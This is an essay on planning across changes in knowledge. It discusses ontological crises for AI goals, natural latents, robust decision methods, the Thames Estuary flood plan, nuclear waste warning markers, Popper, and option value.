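Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose goal is to increase the amount of diamond in the world. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But suppose the programmers know about atoms and not about nuclei, and build a machine that can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic constituents of the world. When it meets evidence of quantum physics, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest hypothesis left to it is that its webcam is showing the output of a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The machine will then try to increase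 the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, and in effect ignore the world its programmers live in.

The common-sense response is to redefine carbon as any atom with six protons in its nucleus and carry on. Yudkowsky calls this *utility rebinding* and writes that nobody has a formula for it. One approach is to describe diamond by the role it plays, so that the machine can look for whatever plays that role in each new model. The description might be structural, such as "things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron", or causal, such as "whatever causes pictures of diamonds".

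If the sanitary board had aimed to remove "whatever it is about filthy places that makes people ill", it would have gone after smells at first and the water supply later, without changing its goal. Unlike de Blanc's method, a goal stated this way can guide a plan before anyone knows what the new ontology will be. But the planner has to describe the role in terms that survive the change of concepts. Aiming to remove "whatever it is *in the air* of filthy places that makes people ill" would not have led the board to the water supply. More than one thing can also fill the same role. For example, the causes of a picture of a diamond include a camera as well as a diamond. Yudkowsky would have the machine ask its programmers about such ambiguities, but he points out that it must be able to identify them. If its goal defines a programmer as something composed of carbon atoms, it may be unable to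 do so once its concept of a carbon atom changes.

Even a good description leaves borderline cases. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. An agent with no concept of a neutron could not have asked whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and its old goal does not determine the answer. Yudkowsky compares this with the moral status of chimpanzees. People who used to think of minds as wholes have learned that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of these parts and lack others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of these parts is also deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

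*Rescuing the utility function*, another article by Yudkowsky, published on the explanatory website Arbital, proposes a default rule for such revisions: if something you value turns out to consist of something else, value that in the same way. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends that they accept that warm water is as warm as ever and that they now know what warmth is, rather than despair because heat is not a fundamental part of the universe. The case is more complicated if they also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, because the new theory splits their old category and they have to decide whether both parts are still worth having.

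The rule suits things that have turned out to have parts. For things that turned out not to exist, such as miasma, Yudkowsky has a different suggestion. He imagines people who adopted the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and came to think that caloric was what made warmth good. Once they learn that there is no caloric, they can go back to the feelings about warmth that they had before they adopted the theory and connect those to the new physics, rather than look for the nearest thing to caloric. The sanitary reformers, who cared about miasma only for the sake of health, could do the same. This works as long as the planner had an earlier reason and can still identify it.

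### Preferences over propositions

The trouble in all these cases comes partly from the assumption that a goal must assign a value to complete states of the world, described in the most basic terms available. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that it needn't. He draws on a version of decision theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent gives probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "I buy the flat" or "nobody in Soho catches cholera". It doesn't have to break them down into complete worlds, and there may be no complete worlds, because one can always add more detail to a proposition. The values only have to fit together. If A and B can't both be true, then:

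V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

A tenant can value buying the flat at 50 without first valuing the purchase separately under low and high interest rates. If the two are equally likely, the tenant can later split the 50 into 80 for buying with low rates and 20 for buying with high ones. Similarly, someone can value tables, chairs and human welfare without a view on quantum fields, and a new theory of quantum fields doesn't remove any of the propositions she cares about.

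This is a better description of how people hold most of their goals than a function over arrangements of particles, and it makes refinement easy to handle. But when a revision empties a proposition such as "there is little miasma over London" of content, the equation doesn't determine what the board should value in its place. In a review published with Demski's essay, the reviewer makes a similar complaint. The reviewer agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions or how observations should change the propositions' values. The reviewer prefers a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps utility functions and changes how the agent calculates expectations, though it has its own restrictions.

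### Concepts that are guaranteed to translate

A planner would benefit from knowing in advance which of her concepts will still make sense to people with a different ontology. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. Each explains the observations with a *latent variable*, which the agent infers rather than observes directly. Alice wants to be sure that Bob could work out the value of her variable from the value of his, whichever variable he uses.

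She can be sure of this exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once she knows its value, X₁ tells her nothing further about X₂. If a die has an unknown bias, each roll is evidence about the next, but someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about one roll from another.
- **Redundancy.** She can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches in a photograph of a bicycle, either may be enough to show the bicycle's colour.

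A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very nearly one. A measurement in any part of the container gives nearly the same temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one part reveal almost nothing about the details of a distant part.

Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, since he is trying to explain everything that connects X₁ with X₂. His variable must therefore contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share. Because of redundancy, the value of Alice's variable is information that they share, so Bob's variable determines hers. The converse holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his explanation. For Alice's variable to be recoverable in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each be enough on their own to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

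Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem holds approximately when its conditions do. In their example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree, and knowing the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

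The theorem applies to de Blanc's thermostat. If its programmer had stated the goal in terms of what thermometers in different parts of the room have in common, rather than in terms of atoms, the goal would have carried over to quantum physics. The new theory makes nearly the same predictions for the thermometers, and it has to account for their agreement. Unlike a map between the two ontologies, this approach would not have required anyone to know the new theory in advance.

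The concept of miasma would have failed the test. Two households could fall ill together because they drank from the same pump, so even someone who knew how foul the air was in each could learn about illness in one from illness in the other. In principle, a statistician could have found this correlation without knowing what was in the water, and could have warned the board not to state its goal in terms of miasma.

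The guarantee has conditions that a long-run planner can't check. Her successors must divide the evidence into X₁ and X₂ as she does and agree with her predictions about both. If her theory's predictions were wrong, the guarantee doesn't cover its concepts, even those that seemed to be natural latents at the time. Many sets of observations have no natural latent, so the things a planner cares about most may not be natural latents. Nobody has shown that justice or happiness is one. The theorem also guarantees only that successors will be able to work out the old quantity, and they may see no reason to care about it.

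Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a weaker form of redundancy, in which X₁ and X₂ need not determine the variable, but once you know one, you learn nothing more about the variable from the other. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs at exactly the temperatures that give you goose pimples. From either sign you can learn which side of a threshold the temperature is on, but not the temperature itself, and checking the other sign adds nothing. The temperature therefore meets the weaker condition, while which side of the threshold it is on meets the strict one. In practice, variables of the weaker kind are easier to look for in data.

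In August 2025 the two researchers announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever an approximate variable of the weaker kind exists, an approximate strict one does too. One step was invalid, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes counterexamples in which the error from that step has no limit. Lorell proved the result in August 2026 with help from language models, and the proof was checked by computer. It shows that the strict variable's errors add up to at most 1,771 times those of the weaker one, and others soon reduced this factor to 96. That is still too large for most purposes, since errors of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits, nearly as much uncertainty as in a coin toss. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2.

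A related theory by Sam Eisenstat deals with whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. To keep the pile small, the manager should put material that several answers share into its own notebook. Differential equations would get one, for example, because questions about fluids and animal populations both need them. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organizing the material contain approximately equivalent concepts. However, the manager has to know the full list of questions beforehand, so the Board of Health could have organized its answers about smells perfectly and still had no notebook on water.

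*Condensation and Relevance* acknowledges that both theories start from a few variables on which the agents already agree, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Whether different minds will share many concepts is a separate, empirical question. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which it summarizes as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on the same useful summaries of the world. There is some evidence for the hypothesis, since babies learn words from a handful of examples and different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. But *An Ontology of Representations* objects that current AI systems all learn from a world at human scale, seen through human instruments and theories, so their agreement may reflect what they have in common with us. This objection is a good one for long-run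 plans, because the concepts that everyone shares today might all depend on conditions that won't last.

### How people manage, and whether a right translation exists

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, thinks people have kept their interest in food and friendship through several revolutions in physics because they never really replaced their ontology. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house, with a goal stated in terms of everyday objects. A prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and its model now contains only particles. People avoid this by continuing to see the world as themselves, other people and inert matter, and using physics only for particular calculations, so they never have to say which movements of particles amount to pain.

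Dai considers this clever but doubts it would work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. A goal such as "give everyone an equal say" depends on there being a definite number of people.

The usual example of a human ontological crisis is loss of religious faith. LessWrong's entry on the term describes a believer whose motives suddenly seem obsolete and who has to reconstruct their preferences. Dai thinks this is hardly a crisis at all, because a world of people and matter is much the same as one of gods, people and matter with the number of gods set to zero. He is right that the change is small, but what the person's goals depended on matters more. Someone who believed in God but valued kindness for its own sake can carry on much as before. But as a commenter on Dai's essay points out, a believer who ranked God's displeasure above every other evil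 may have ignored most other considerations except as signs of what God wanted, and now has to weigh them for the first time.

Yudkowsky describes three responses open to someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God. They can mourn the loss of goodness as irreplaceable, apply the theory to the nearest thing to a god, or return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory. Each is consistent, in that someone who has adopted one has no reason to switch. He thinks most people will find the last the most appealing, but he sees a danger in applying it everywhere. Many people came to oppose slavery partly because they believed that God had created all souls equal. If they had rejected every moral conclusion that rested on a mistaken belief, they might have stopped opposing slavery.

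There is probably not always a single right way to translate a goal into new concepts. *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that the standard examples make the problem look easier than it is, because most people can see at once how they would want to resolve them. A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that there are several problems under one name. Sometimes the new theory describes the old thing in finer detail, as with heat. Sometimes many different things in the new theory can play the old thing's role, and sometimes the two sets of concepts have no common measure. There is little reason to expect one procedure to handle all of these.

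Dai raises the possibility that no translation is acceptable. Many people want their morality not to be arbitrary, but evolution put people's moral concepts together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate them. A commenter replies that there are probably too many translations rather than too few, because many goals defined over particles would make the robot pick up coins in an ordinary house. These goals would differ only in situations the robot's designer never considered. The commenter's view seems more likely for most goals, though it is not much more comforting. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant suggests leaving such cases open, so that there need be no answer to whether a diamond survives being taken apart and rebuilt molecule by molecule.

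A jeweller can safely leave that question open. Doing so is harder for someone planning for the next thousand years, because most of the plan's results will fall in situations of this kind. If "human welfare" has several equally good translations into the concepts of the year 3000, people who agree completely about what they want today may have goals best served by different acts. They could choose a translation now, knowing little about the options, or leave the choice to their successors, whose values may have changed along with their concepts.

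## Making plans that can be corrected along the way

A planner who can change course later doesn't have to settle every question about the year 3000 today. Many engineers and policy analysts work under what they call *deep uncertainty*, where people can't agree on the probabilities or even on which model of the situation to use. They advise choosing a plan that does tolerably well under many pictures of the world, rather than the best plan for one, and including points at which somebody reviews it.

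### Why nobody can write a complete plan

In standard decision theory, a planner never needs to revise her plan. She draws a tree that branches wherever events could go more than one way, and writes an instruction for every point where she will have to choose. She later learns from evidence which branch she is on, and follows the instruction she wrote for it.

Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, shows why this fails for someone who expects to make discoveries. She extends her work with Karni from a single discovery to a series of periods. The available actions stay the same, but the list of known consequences can grow.

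Suppose a farmer uses a new fertiliser every year and knows of two possible results, a good harvest and a poor one. An ordinary tree covering three years has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. If something unforeseen can also happen, the first year has three branches, and each surprise becomes a known result that adds a branch to every later year. The tree then has 10 paths after two years and 37 after three. The extra paths make planning harder, but the farmer has a bigger problem. She can plan to stop using the fertiliser if anything new happens, but she can't plan a different response to each surprise because she can't tell the surprises apart in advance.

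Vierø's agent therefore relies on estimates. In period *t* she maximizes:

V = u(cₜ) + E[Σ β^(τ−t) × u(c\*τ)], summed over the later periods τ

Here u is the value of what she consumes, cₜ is her consumption now, c\*τ is her present estimate of her consumption in period τ, and β is a discount factor, usually below 1, that gives later periods less weight. The estimates and the expectation E both depend on what she is aware of in period *t*. To keep the problem manageable for the agent, Vierø also assumes as an axiom that she lumps undiscovered consequences together.

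The agent's plans are consistent looking forward but not necessarily looking back. She always intends to carry out her current plan, but after a discovery she may abandon it while still believing it was right given what she was aware of when she made it.

This is a good reason to plan for revision, but Vierø's agent becomes aware of a new consequence as soon as it occurs, and all her original actions are still available afterwards. People who burned coal in the nineteenth century had neither advantage. Carbon dioxide built up for decades before anyone detected the warming, and by then nobody had a practical way to remove it from the air.

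### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the method now known as *robust decision making* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts begin with several candidate plans and a list of factors that might vary. They build a computer model that links the plans and factors to the results people care about, then test every plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of values for those factors. Each combination is treated as a "what if", so analysts don't have to say how likely it is.

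One way to compare the plans is by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a scenario than the best plan for that scenario. In this invented example, a coastal town must choose a sea wall. The figures are total costs in millions of pounds, including flood damage, with regret in brackets.

| | Sea rises 0.3 m | Sea rises 1 m | Sea rises 1.8 m | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 (0) | 120 (45) | 320 (230) | 230 |
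| High wall | 90 (70) | 90 (15) | 90 (0) | 70 |
| Low wall on wide foundations, raised if necessary | 35 (15) | 75 (0) | 105 (15) | 15 |

If the town gave the three scenarios probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the ordinary low wall would have the lowest expected cost, at £34 million compared with about £40 million for the wall on wide foundations. But a town that doesn't trust those probabilities may prefer the wide foundations, which cost at most £15 million more than the best choice in any scenario.

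Next, the analysts look for the conditions in which the leading plan fails, using a computer to find what the bad runs have in common. Suppose the raisable wall does badly mainly when the sea rises by more than 20 cm during the ten years it takes to raise the money and finish the work. The analysts might then amend the plan so that the town sets the money aside in advance, and run it through the scenarios again. They repeat this until the town is willing to accept the failures that remain.

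The town considers probabilities at the end, when it asks whether a rise that fast is likely enough to justify the extra cost. This is much easier than assigning a probability to every scenario at the start. But regret depends on which plans and scenarios the analysts include. For example, a fourth scenario with a rise of 4 m could make all three walls useless.

### Adaptive pathways

The raisable wall is a good choice only if someone notices that the sea is rising and raises the wall in time. *Adaptive pathways*, a method that water planners developed in the Netherlands and Britain, deals with this directly. It works roughly as follows:

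1. State what the plan must achieve in a way that people can check, such as keeping the yearly chance of a flood below 1 in 1,000.
2. For each measure, work out its *tipping point*, the conditions in which it would no longer achieve this.
3. Find the measures that could take over at that point, and draw the possible sequences as a map of routes.
4. Choose *signposts*, which are quantities to monitor, and give each a *trigger*, the value at which work on the next measure must begin.
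5. Start with measures that are useful on every route, keep monitoring, and switch routes if necessary.

The trigger has to come before the tipping point because building takes time:

trigger level = tipping point − (rate of rise × time needed to build)

Suppose a barrier can cope with another 60 cm of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 6 mm a year, it will rise 18 cm during the work, so the trigger for starting work is a rise of 42 cm. At 12 mm a year, the trigger is 24 cm. The planners still need to forecast the rate for the next 30 years, and if it speeds up unexpectedly, they may start too late even if they have monitored the sea level carefully.

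### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, which operators close when a high tide or storm surge threatens London. Engineers designed it to last until 2030, allowing for the sea to rise 8 mm a year, according to AP-PLAT's *Thames Barrier to Prevent Flood Damage in United Kingdom*. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a monitoring review by the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, gives a slower average rise at Southend of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, and 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The slower rise probably helps to explain why the agency later judged that the barrier could serve until 2070.

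Work on a plan for the whole estuary began in 2002. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world*, describe how the planners reversed the usual order. They first asked how far the water would have to rise before each existing defence became inadequate, and then turned to climate projections.

| Rise in water level | What it meant to the planners |
|---|---|
| 0.9 m | most likely rise in extreme water levels by 2100 |
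| 2.3 m | the most that an improved version of the present barrier could cope with |
| 2.7 m | worst case for 2100, after detailed modelling |
| 4.2 m | first estimate of the worst case, deliberately pessimistic |
| 5 m | rise in mean sea level beyond which London might have to give up some land |

The planners devised four main packages of measures to cover everything up to 4.2 m. One ends with improving the present barrier, and another with building a new barrage across the river. Raising the smaller defences first would extend the life of the whole system, so the choice between packages could wait until about 2050. When modelling cut the worst case from 4.2 m to 2.7 m, the near-term recommendations didn't change. A plan fitted to a single forecast would probably have needed redoing.

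Reeder and Ranger note that keeping the choice open can mean costly repairs to old structures, or leave people exposed while they wait for new ones. The planners did a conventional cost-benefit analysis and found that the delay was worth the cost.

The agency published the plan in 2012. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, wildlife habitat and public attitudes. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what the first full update changed:

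| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (January 2023) reported that the sea was rising at about the rate in the original plan, and concluded that this gave no reason to move the 2070 date. The upstream deadline did move, mainly because of a better calculation of how often operators would have to close the barrier. If they close it more than about 50 times a year on average, they don't have enough time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would let them leave it open on more tides.

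Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe the simulation that led planners to make the deadline 15 years earlier. It combines rising seas with storm surges, forecasting errors and natural tidal cycles that last several years. The barrier reaches its limit of 50 closures sooner because of the peaks of those cycles. The method succeeded here, since the planners found and corrected an error decades before it could do harm.

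The update also brought back the option of storing floodwater on land, which the original planners had rejected after modelling it in more detail. The agency reinstated it because, by 2023, the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together.

The Environment Agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026. The same month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it does take that long, the decision was due in 2020 for a replacement by 2050, or is due in 2030 for one by 2060, which is still ten years before the deadline in the updated plan.

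The officials blame heavier use than anticipated, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, puts the total since 1982 at more than 221. The agency had described the barrier as nearing its 200th closure in early 2021, which suggests that operators closed it only four or five times a year between then and Rosanes's count. The warning therefore seems to depend more on projections than on closures so far. Rosanes also reports doubts within the agency about whether it can raise the upstream defences in time, because so many landowners are involved. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length.

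The route map doesn't extend far beyond this century. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports on a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 m around Britain by 2100, well within the plan's range. In the study's worst case for 2300, the rise is more than 15 m, three times the level at which the planners thought London might have to retreat.

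### A warning that has to last 10,000 years

Some plans have to work without later correction. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant holds radioactive waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a bed of salt deep under New Mexico. People who drill there for oil or minerals in the distant future might release it. Sandia National Laboratories' *The use of protective barriers to deter inadvertent human intrusion* considers how to protect the site for 9,900 years after people stop actively controlling it.

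Sandia first asked four teams of experts to describe the societies that might live near the site over the next 10,000 years. It relied on expert judgement because experiments, observation and models could not settle the matter, as Trauth explains in *Expert judgement on inadvertent human intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*. It then asked two more teams to design a system of markers and estimate how well it would work. One of these teams included an anthropologist, an archaeologist and an astronomer who searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, according to the team's report.

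The markers' designers had to address people whose language and concepts they couldn't know. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports that the experts agreed the site must be marked and the messages must be truthful and informative. A false curse might scare people off for a while, but those who saw through it would have less reason to believe the other messages.

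Most of their other principles are ways to avoid relying on any one thing surviving. Trauth and colleagues report that the experts wanted several kinds of marker, made of materials that nobody would want to reuse, with messages in words, pictures and scientific diagrams. They also wanted the messages to range from simple to complex, so that a reader who has no concept of radiation may still understand that the place is dangerous, and one who knows physics can find out why.

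The messages should differ in kind, because a single change can make similar messages fail together. Suppose the experts carve a warning in five languages, and each has a 30% chance of being readable when a driller arrives. If the chances are independent, the driller has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of being able to read at least one. But if the main risk is that people stop reading old scripts altogether, all five would fail together, and the chance is not much better than 30%. A picture might survive that change, though the driller may read a sequence of pictures in the wrong order.

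One team wanted to use the landscape itself as a warning. They suggested, among other designs, a field of giant stone thorns, because they thought some shapes feel threatening to people in any culture. They wanted the site to convey, among other things, that "this place is not a place of honor". Researchers can test such shapes on people from many present-day cultures, but not on people living in the year 9000. A huge monument might also attract treasure hunters, and its designers would be long dead by the time anyone found out.

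To supplement the stone markers, the experts' last principle calls for an international effort to preserve knowledge of where nuclear waste is and what it contains. Each generation could translate the records into its own language and concepts, so this is the one part of the system that people could keep correcting. Unlike the markers, though, it would fail if institutions collapsed.

### Monitoring for something nobody expected

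In a robust decision analysis, the scenarios vary quantities that the model already contains. With a computer, the sanitary board of the 1840s could have tested its sewers against thousands of combinations of heat, rainfall and foul air, and draining filth away from houses would have reduced disease in every run. But a plan can do well in every scenario and still fail because of something that none of them varies.

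Reeder and Ranger accept part of this, admitting that the method needs thresholds and that planners may not know them, as happened with the estuary's ecosystems. They reply that planners can propose a threshold, challenge it, and monitor it more closely if it turns out to matter. They also recommend measures that don't depend on what causes a flood, such as emergency planning, good maintenance and better warning systems. An evacuation plan can save lives whether a flood comes from a storm surge or from some failure that no engineer has thought of. But this helps only with unexpected causes of flooding, and planners may next be surprised by something unrelated to floods.

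Monitoring can detect things missing from the planners' model if it covers results as well as suspected causes. Victorian officials couldn't learn about contaminated water from records of ground height, but they could see from the count of cholera deaths that something was killing people, whatever they believed the cause to be. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) says that some of its indicators are meant to help identify changes the plan didn't envisage, which might call for different types of measures.

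The condition of the flood walls is probably the best example. Between the 2016 and 2021 reviews, the share of walls and embankments that met their target fell from 98.6% to 97.5%, and more of them dropped to lower grades. Inspectors could see the decline without knowing its cause, and the agency concluded that the walls and embankments might be deteriorating faster than it had expected.

However, people still have to choose which results to record, and some results appear very late. If a committee had monitored England's cotton mills from 1830, recording output, wages, accidents and smoke, it would have learned a great deal about the mills but nothing about their effect on the climate. Monitoring can also lapse when something unexpected happens. The Environment Agency planned to survey public attitudes to flood risk for its 2021 review but cancelled the survey because of the coronavirus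 pandemic.

Computer scientists have some formal results on when an agent can discover what it is missing by deliberately exploring. The planners' methods don't guarantee that anyone will discover what is missing, but they make it easier to respond once somebody does.

### Popper on correction and foresight

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that people should rely on correction because their foresight is limited. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he pointed out that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because working out a future discovery today would mean making it today. So nobody can predict a society's future well enough to plan the whole of it.

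Popper recommended *piecemeal* change, in which a reformer makes a limited adjustment, compares the results with what she expected, and looks out for the unwanted consequences that every reform has. If she remakes a whole society at once, too many things change together for anyone to tell which measure caused which result, so she can't learn from her mistakes even if she is willing to admit them.

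In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he also warned that a blueprint for an ideal society takes so long to carry out that people's ideals may change on the way. Their successors may find that great sacrifices have gone toward something they don't want. He preferred to work against definite evils such as hunger and disease, which people can recognize without agreeing on an ideal. Such goals are also more likely to survive a change of theory, as the sanitary reformers' concern for health did.

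The London plan shows how quickly aims can change. In 2012, the planners concentrated on the benefits of reducing flood risk. The 2023 update gives far more weight to wildlife, carbon emissions and access to the river. People who share these newer aims will see the change as an improvement, but someone who cares only about flooding might see it as a distraction, and a review procedure can't settle which of them is right.

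Popper's advice works well when people can quickly see the effects of a change, trace them to their cause, and undo a mistake. A small change doesn't always meet these conditions. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the invasive prickly pear cactus, and it worked. Steele and Stefánsson note that other introductions of this kind in Australia ended less well. An insect is very hard to remove once it has spread, even though its release may have looked like a modest experiment.

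Piecemeal change can also hide a harm that appears only when many small steps add up. Each new coal-fired mill had a negligible effect on the atmosphere. A careful reformer who compared each mill's results with her expectations would have found nothing wrong and approved the next one.

For these reasons, correction can replace only some kinds of foresight. Even a planner who can't predict her mistakes needs some idea of which kinds of mistake her successors could still correct.

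## Keeping options open for better-informed successors

A planner who expects later generations to know more than she does has a reason to leave decisions to them. She can avoid irreversible steps and help those generations choose well. Economists worked out the case for avoiding such steps in the 1970s, using decisions about single valleys and forests. Philosophers who care about the far future have since applied it to civilization as a whole, where it is much harder to tell which acts keep options open.

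### The value of waiting to learn

Building on wild land is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land for now can still choose to build when she knows more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, pointed out that a common way of deciding whether to build ignored this advantage. Planners estimated the average benefit of preserving the land and compared it with the benefit of building.

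Suppose a landowner can develop a site now for a gain of 10. There is a 0.3 chance that people will later discover something, such as a medicinal plant, that makes the site worth 30 if she has preserved it. Otherwise the preserved site is worth nothing. If she waits to find out and then develops, the delay reduces her gain to 8.

| Plan | Discovery (0.3) | No discovery (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
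| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Preserve for good | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, then choose | 30 (preserve) | 8 (develop) | 14.6 |

An owner who considers only the first two plans will develop now and miss the best one. *Quasi-option value* is what she gains from being able to act on the news. If she kept the site but learned nothing, her best choice would be to go on preserving it, which is worth 9. The chance to learn raises this to 14.6, so the quasi-option value is 5.6. Once she has developed the site, the same news is worth nothing to her. This holds even if she doesn't dislike risk, because the figures are ordinary expected values.

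Even a small chance of a discovery can justify waiting. If the chance is *p*, waiting is worth 30*p* + 8(1 − *p*), which is more than the 10 from developing now when *p* is above 1/11. Preserving the site permanently is better than developing now only when *p* is above 1/3.

The calculation assumes that the news will arrive whatever the owner does. If she can find out what the site contains only by digging it up, waiting teaches her nothing and is worth 9, so she should develop now. Waiting can also close options. If the delay cut the gain from later development to 1, waiting would be worth 9.7, and she should still develop now. London's flood planners faced this problem, because people remain exposed to floods while planners delay a decision.

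### Flexibility without a list of discoveries

An owner waiting for a botanist's report can reasonably estimate the chance of finding a medicinal plant and its value. If nobody can yet describe the discovery, it is unclear how anyone could arrive at the chance of 0.3 or the value of 30.

The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that a person can value flexibility in a coherent way without describing what she might learn. He considered how someone ranks *menus*, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. He assumed that she can rank every menu and that adding options never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding an option to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no benefit either. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if by this formula:

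V(menu) = Σ max U(x, s), where the maximum is over the options x in the menu and the sum is over the states s

The states are *subjective*. An observer infers them from the person's ranking, and each is just a way in which she might later value her options. For example, if the landowner ranks "preserve or develop later" above either option alone, she acts as if there were at least two states, one that favours preserving and one that favours developing. These entries reproduce the earlier figures:

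| Menu | State 1 | State 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve only | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Develop later only | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8 |
| Either | 9 | 5.6 | 14.6 |

She doesn't need to know what would bring about state 1. But each entry is a probability multiplied by a value, so the 9 could be a 0.3 chance of 30 or a 0.1 chance of 90, and we can't tell which from her ranking of menus.

Different sets of subjective states can also produce the same ranking of menus in Kreps's theory. In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini removed most of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries and adding assumptions like those of expected-value theory. We can then infer from a person's choices which later rankings of the options she allows for, but we can't separate how likely each one is from how much it matters.

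These results show that a taste for flexibility makes sense even in someone who can't say what she is waiting for. Neither they nor Karni and Vierø's theorem about the value of a surprise shows that her taste has the right strength. She must also know which options she is choosing whether to keep open. A landowner in 1800 could have valued the choice between keeping and felling a forest, but not the option of selling its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide.

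### Proposals for the long run

Extinction would close more options than anything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom groups it with other *existential catastrophes*, which permanently and drastically destroy the potential for a good future. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be another. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of avoiding any such catastrophe.

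*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi from the research organization Forethought, argues that this rule is too narrow. They are concerned with lock-in more generally, including events that would make the future permanently somewhat worse without ruining it. In their example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. A world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all future times.

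They split the effect of an act *x*, compared with a baseline *b* of doing nothing useful, into two parts:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. Suppose K is 100 without a world government, and forming one would raise P from 0.99 to 1 but lower K by 5. The lower risk of extinction would add 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value, and the worse future would subtract 1 × 5 = 5, for a total of −4. Under maxipok, the rule of maximizing P, the planner should form the government anyway. A planner who wants to keep options open faces the same difficulty, because the act that best protects humanity's survival may close off other choices.

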